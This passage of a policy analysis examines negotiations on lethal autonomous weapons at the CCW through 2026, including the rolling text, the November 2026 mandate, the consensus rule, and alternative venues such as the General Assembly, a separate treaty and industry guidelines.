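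Austria and the chair disagree less about the text than about what the concessions achieved. A common characterisation of LAWS is useful to any later negotiation, and in 2016 states could not even agree whether such weapons existed. But Türkiye's statement shows how a government could join the consensus without accepting any new obligation, so the elements show which wording states can tolerate more than which limits they will accept.

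### Geiß's 2016 proposals beside the draft

Several of the precautions Geiß recommended in 2016 have counterparts in the December draft. His proposal for liability without fault does not.

| Geiß in 2016 | Rolling text of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| No legal personality for robots | Responsibility cannot pass to machines |
| Automatic deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism |
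| Real-time monitoring | No express provision |
| Conservative programming, such as "shoot second" | No rule on when to fire, but limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements |
| Stricter duties in riskier surroundings | Human judgement and control appropriate to the context |
| Weapons review as a starting point | Review, plus testing, training and a new review after major changes |
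| Strict or presumed liability | No provision |

In den Bosch's summary of the agreed elements does not mention a liability regime either. In Geiß's scenario, a carefully tested weapon unexpectedly breaks the law. If the rule State A broke requires fault, the state could therefore have followed every recommendation in the draft and still owe the victims nothing.

Geiß also wanted binding precautions, whereas most of those in the December draft are things states "should" do. They could still help settle what due diligence requires, because a court or a foreign ministry could cite a list adopted by consensus as a benchmark. Türkiye seems to have foreseen this kind of use, because it called the elements a mere "technical reference" and denied that accepting them meant recognising customary law.

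None of this shows that Geiß influenced the draft. The chair built it from states' proposals, and many people could have independently thought of a switch that turns the weapon off. A paper from 2016 also cannot be a comment on the draft, which had not yet been written.

### UNIDIR's scenarios

While states were negotiating, Geiß's institute, UNIDIR, worked on how existing law would apply in practice. In March 2026 it previewed a field manual on LAWS and IHL for delegates in Geneva. According to UNODA's notice, the manual included realistic air, land and sea situations in both interstate and civil wars, with questions to guide a legal analysis. In July the institute launched a compendium of scenarios on possible uses of LAWS and the difficulties of complying with IHL. Lopez Conte (2026) presented the compendium on the institute's website in *Navigating international humanitarian law in the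 age of autonomy*.

UNIDIR then scheduled four 90-minute workshops during the Group's last session, one each morning from 31 August to 3 September. They were open to any delegate, and each used different scenarios from the compendium. Delegates could work through a concrete attack before arguing about the draft's wording later in the day, and they could discuss whether the attack would be lawful without taking a position on a treaty. The compendium and the workshops are the institute's work, and they are not evidence of what Geiß thinks of the rolling text or of either mandate.

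### The November 2026 mandate

The Group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus on its future work. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair had not intended in March to include any recommendations and wanted to leave the next steps entirely to the conference. By September, governments already wanted very different things. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and warned that another round of deliberation would solve nothing. Russia wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussions. The United Kingdom asked for a mandate that could command broad support and preserve the September consensus, and did not call for a treaty.

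Two detailed proposals for a protocol followed in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru allowed more time in his draft of 23 October, which provided for 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Schialer put it forward as the designated chair of the committee responsible for LAWS, so it was more an attempt at compromise than a Peruvian national position.

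The conference accepted neither. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The meeting ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November, following hours of argument over a few words.

Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, told reporters that the November 2026 mandate calls for "the elaboration of an international instrument" on LAWS over the next two years (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Thöni said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and delegations had settled on "elaborate" instead.

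The Group's job from 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument, and states are now to produce the instrument itself. Switzerland's foreign ministry described the new task as a mandate to begin drafting, in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The two-year term matches Schialer's timetable, but the mandate lacks his commitment to a protocol. A government that opposes a treaty can therefore take part until 2028 and still insist on a political declaration at the end. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Thöni expects the work to establish which of these weapons IHL forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation.

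## Slow progress, consensus and other places to make rules

Geiß lectured at Tsinghua University in Beijing in mid-2026, a few months before the Review Conference. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Geiß called a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current geopolitical climate and urged governments and industry to turn to pragmatic dialogue.

He said countries broadly agreed that humanitarian law must apply to AI weapons, that humans must keep control over the use of force, and that AI must stay out of nuclear command and control. But countries that agree on a principle may still disagree about what it requires. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia accepted in September 2026 that humanitarian law applies fully and called human control important, but said each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. The Geneva talks do not cover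 the nuclear principle because they take place under the CCW, which deals with conventional weapons.

Military AI covers much more than LAWS. In the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran, the United States picked about a thousand targets with the help of AI, according to *Killerroboter* (2026), the Swiss weekly WOZ's report on the Review Conference. One of them was a girls' school in Minab, where more than 168 people died. Software that only suggests targets is not a LAWS, because an officer still has to act on the suggestion. A convention on military AI would presumably have to cover such software, but a LAWS protocol would not. Geiß's forecast was therefore about a much broader treaty than the one under discussion in Geneva. He may think a LAWS protocol is just as unrealistic, or that it is within reach because it is narrower.

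Geiß also suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. He presented it as a wish, and said the United States and China should address it. Yang gives no example of a threshold, so it is unclear whether Geiß meant weapons that choose their own targets, AI in nuclear systems or something else. Leaving the definition to scientists is appealing because diplomats have spent a decade arguing over what a LAWS is. Checking compliance would be harder, because satellite pictures do not show what software a drone runs.

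### What Geiß has said about pace and venues

Geiß has said little in public about where states should make rules on autonomous weapons. His clearest and oldest statement on this is from October 2015, when he recommended that Germany seek a ban at the CCW and, if necessary, elsewhere, so he had at least considered that the CCW might fail.

His interview with Genève internationale, which seems to date from September 2021, is much more general and does not mention LAWS. Asked what global governance should look like in 20 or 30 years, he echoed Guterres's remark that no country can solve its challenges alone, and agreed that governance must include civil society, the private sector and young people. He also said UNIDIR was exploring partnerships with companies, particularly on space and new technology, so his appeal to industry in Beijing was not new.

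As director, Geiß seems to have made no public statement in English, German or French about the Group's pace, its consensus rule or the idea of moving the talks. His apparent shift from pressing for a ban in 2015 to settling for dialogue in 2026 is not necessarily a change of view. In 2015 he was recommending a goal to one government, while in 2026 he was predicting what governments in general would accept on a broader subject.

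### The argument for staying in the CCW

Russia calls the CCW the best possible forum for discussing LAWS and considers talks elsewhere counterproductive. The United Kingdom calls it "uniquely suited" to the work. Russia's praise is easy to discount, because Russia sees no case for new restrictions and can block them in the CCW.

Some countries that want a treaty say much the same, though. At the September meeting, South Africa demanded a clear negotiating mandate but also warned that moving the discussion out of the CCW would deepen divisions. Singapore acknowledged that many see a legally binding instrument as the gold standard, but said a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with significant LAWS capabilities stayed out. South Korea wanted all major states in the process for similar reasons.

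Reto Wollenmann, who advises Switzerland's foreign ministry on AI and international security, told WOZ that the CCW is one of the last processes on humanitarian law in which the United States, China and Russia still work together. The United States has withdrawn from the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council, but it still attends the CCW talks. Wollenmann thinks this cooperation is valuable in itself. That is a reasonable view for a diplomat whose job is to keep rival powers talking, but it is a low standard for a forum that is supposed to produce rules.

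The Guardian reported that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). That is accurate if one excludes the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war. The Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* attributes the "alarmingly slow progress" partly to the working methods that the CCW's rules impose, but mostly to tension and mistrust between states.

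States could move faster in another forum whether the main obstacle is the rules of the talks or mistrust. If it is the rules, they could take most of the other states with them, but if it is mistrust, they would probably have to proceed without Russia and the United States.

In March 2026, the Group's own chair, Robert in den Bosch, called for urgent progress, Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. "If we wait then it almost gets to a stage where you're too late," he told the Reuters reporter.

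### The failure of 2021

The consensus rule did the most damage in December 2021. A majority in the Group wanted states to negotiate a legally binding instrument. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, a small number of states, including the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Russia, used the rule to block progress on the last day of the Group's session. The Group's final report, dated 8 December, therefore recommended no mandate. The Sixth Review Conference met the following week and also failed to agree, notably because of Russian and American opposition, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*.

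Russia boycotted the next round, in March 2022, in connection with its invasion of Ukraine. Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022), writing for the German research institute SWP, reported that some representatives privately admitted the talks might have failed, and thought it was time to consider alternative formats.

This pessimism was understandable but proved premature. In November 2023 the CCW's member states, including Russia, agreed on the mandate that led to the rolling text. So a failure in the CCW need not be final. The failure still delayed progress by about two years, and armies could keep developing the weapons in the meantime.

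### The consensus report of September 2026

The report of September 2026 is the best evidence in the CCW's favour. The United States said that a common characterisation of LAWS had "long eluded us", and Germany said such substantive consensus was rare in Geneva. No other forum has produced an equally detailed text on autonomous weapons that the United States, Russia and China all accept.

They accepted it only after the late changes that Austria and others regretted. Fersen (2026) writes in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* that Washington mainly wanted latitude in how people exercise judgement over the weapons.

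Brazil said the final version fell short even of existing IHL, in particular the prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. If Brazil is right, consensus produced a text weaker than the law it was supposed to build on. Panama pointed out that the elements are not binding and cannot affect existing obligations. That limits the legal harm, but a government could still quote the weaker wording in its own defence.

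### The observer dispute of November 2026

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November with Russia blocking the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. According to WOZ, Russia wanted to change the rules of procedure so that observers such as the European Union could not speak. From Tuesday, delegations discussed LAWS in informal rounds closed to the public.

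A state that objects to the agenda can delay all other work without revealing its views on weapons, which it would have to do if it objected to a paragraph on human control. The procedural dispute took time from a conference that lasted only five days. It also made it harder for the public to see which governments were resisting a treaty.

At a reception that Monday evening, Wollenmann showed a Peruvian colleague a paragraph on his phone that would open the way to negotiations and let states decide later whether the result would be legally or only politically binding. He then took it to the Americans and the Russians. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the outcome on Saturday morning resembled his paragraph, except that Russia refused the word "negotiate".

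Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. This is too harsh if the new mandate leads to a protocol, but nothing in the mandate prevents the discussions from dragging on as he predicts.

Russia may not deserve all the blame. Britain and India also objected in 2021, and the United States opposed binding rules both times. Under consensus, once one government objects openly, others that agree with it can stay silent, so the outcome does not show how many governments would have blocked negotiations if Russia had given way.

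The CCW itself offers a partial way around a single objector. In September Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on an additional protocol. Human Rights Watch cites a count showing that a majority already supported negotiations. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus. A majority could probably start negotiations this way and still fail to adopt a protocol.

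### Other routes

The alternatives differ in who takes part, how participants decide and whether anyone has to comply.

| Route | Who takes part | How they decide | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | 128 parties, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | Consensus | The protocol, for states that accept it |
| General Assembly resolution | All UN members | Majority vote | Nothing; it is a recommendation |
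| Separate treaty | Any willing state | By rules the participants choose | The treaty, for states that join |
| US–China arrangement | Two governments | Both must agree | Only what they put in a treaty |
| Industry guideline | Companies that choose to follow it | Each company decides for itself | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires it |

Governments knew the difference between voting and consensus when they chose the CCW in 2013. Angela Kane, then the UN's disarmament chief, later wrote in Carnegie Council's *Sistemas de armas autónomas letales* that one nation's ability to block decisions was clearly important to them. The veto was therefore a reason for some governments to take part.

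Austria has done the most to involve the General Assembly. Its ambassador in Geneva explained why at an April 2026 meeting of the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asian security dialogue. Kmentt (2026) argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* that a single forum is not enough, because the Group concentrates on IHL and neglects human rights law, international criminal law, proliferation and the effects on peace and security. The CCW also has gaps in its membership, particularly in Asia. Few countries are developing autonomous weapons, but Kmentt expects the weapons to be cheap and to spread easily, so countries outside the CCW will face them too.

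The Assembly moved in small steps. Seventy states supported a joint statement in 2022. A resolution in 2023 asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and another in 2024 set up informal consultations, where in den Bosch could also hear from states outside the CCW. The 2025 resolution called on the Group to complete its elements under the existing mandate. Austria had not given up on the CCW and was using the Assembly to put pressure on it. Kmentt said he hoped the Group's text would become the basis for negotiations at the Review Conference.

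India replied in September that states must avoid parallel mandates and rules. South Korea also warned against fragmentation. Their concern would be justified if two forums produced conflicting definitions of a LAWS, because a government could then cite whichever suited it. But the Assembly's resolutions have so far supported the Group's work and have not created a rival text. They may also have helped the Group by showing the few reluctant governments how isolated they were.

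Austria held a conference in Vienna in April 2024 because it wanted a broader discussion than the Group's mandate allowed, with more states and civil society taking part, according to VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Officials from 144 countries came. They strongly supported regulation but reached no conclusion on how to regulate the weapons, Klare (2024) reports in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*.

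A majority in the Assembly can start negotiations on a treaty or adopt one, as well as make recommendations. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. The Assembly could adopt a LAWS treaty the same way if the CCW produced a text and a few states then blocked it.

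### A treaty among the willing

Supporters of the 1997 landmine convention and the 2008 cluster munition convention negotiated outside the UN's consensus forums and quickly got clear prohibitions. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither convention.

The Friedrich Ebert Foundation (FES), which published Geiß's 2015 study, has since published *Code and Conflict*, which argues that legal rules would reduce risks and protect civilians better even if some states stayed out. The paper also argues that a broad range of countries could now negotiate these rules, and it recommends cross-regional partnerships that include states with a military interest in the weapons.

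Singapore's objection applies most directly here, because a ban that binds mainly countries without autonomous weapons would change little on the battlefield at first. Members may also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to withdraw from the landmine convention, citing the danger from Russia.

Still, a treaty can affect states that never join it, by making a weapon harder to sell or to defend in public. India seems to take this effect seriously, since in September it asked states to avoid stigmatising emerging technologies. The case for a separate treaty is stronger as a way to limit the spread of these weapons than as a way to restrain the armies that already lead in developing them.

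The ICRC wants binding law and has pressed the CCW to start work on it. In August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a legally binding instrument (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). She and Guterres jointly asked states to open formal negotiations at the November conference (Wiegold, *UN und Rotes Kreuz dringen auf Regeln für autonome Waffensysteme*, 2026). Guterres repeated the request in a video message when the conference opened, asking for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’*, 2026). Two days later the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control. The UN and the ICRC had set 2026 as their target year, and the new mandate runs until 2028.

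Stop Killer Robots measures progress by the number of governments that support a binding instrument. At the midpoint of the conference it counted 98, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That would be more than enough for a separate treaty, and a majority in the Assembly, if all of them were willing to leave the CCW. South Africa's warning suggests that some would hesitate. After the conference, the campaign's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay puts civilians at risk while armies are already deploying the technology.

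The United States, one of the reluctant governments accused of delay, said in September that the Group needed more time to discuss how existing IHL rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. It asked for more sessions each year and for subgroups on particular legal and technical questions. These requests are sensible if the aim is a precise text, but a government that wanted to put off a treaty indefinitely could also make them.

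### Washington, Beijing and the companies

Geiß would like the United States and China to hold talks, which would avoid the problem of getting 128 states to agree. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in China's armed forces, told the same Tsinghua audience that the two countries, as the dominant AI powers, should lead in making rules rather than wait for Europe. They reached a small agreement in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

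That statement was political and described something neither country was likely to give up. Under a moratorium, each would have to forgo a possible military advantage, which is much harder. It would not restrain Russia, Israel or Türkiye unless they chose to follow. In September the Philippines objected to treating autonomous weapons as mainly a matter for the great military powers, since everyone has to live with the result. A bilateral deal might still help in Geneva, because either power would find it difficult to oppose in the CCW what it had already accepted in private.

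Companies can act without waiting for states to agree on rules. In January 2026 UNIDIR published a voluntary guideline for them, the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026). In June UNIDIR (2026) presented its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security as a permanent platform for work on AI governance. Both fit Geiß's call for dialogue with industry, though they are the institute's projects and cover military AI in general.

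Companies can ignore a voluntary guideline, and a firm that follows one may lose a contract to a firm that does not. But a guideline can reach engineers during design and development, the stages that delegations cut from the Group's text. Governments could give it more force by writing it into their procurement contracts, which would require neither a treaty nor anyone else's consent.
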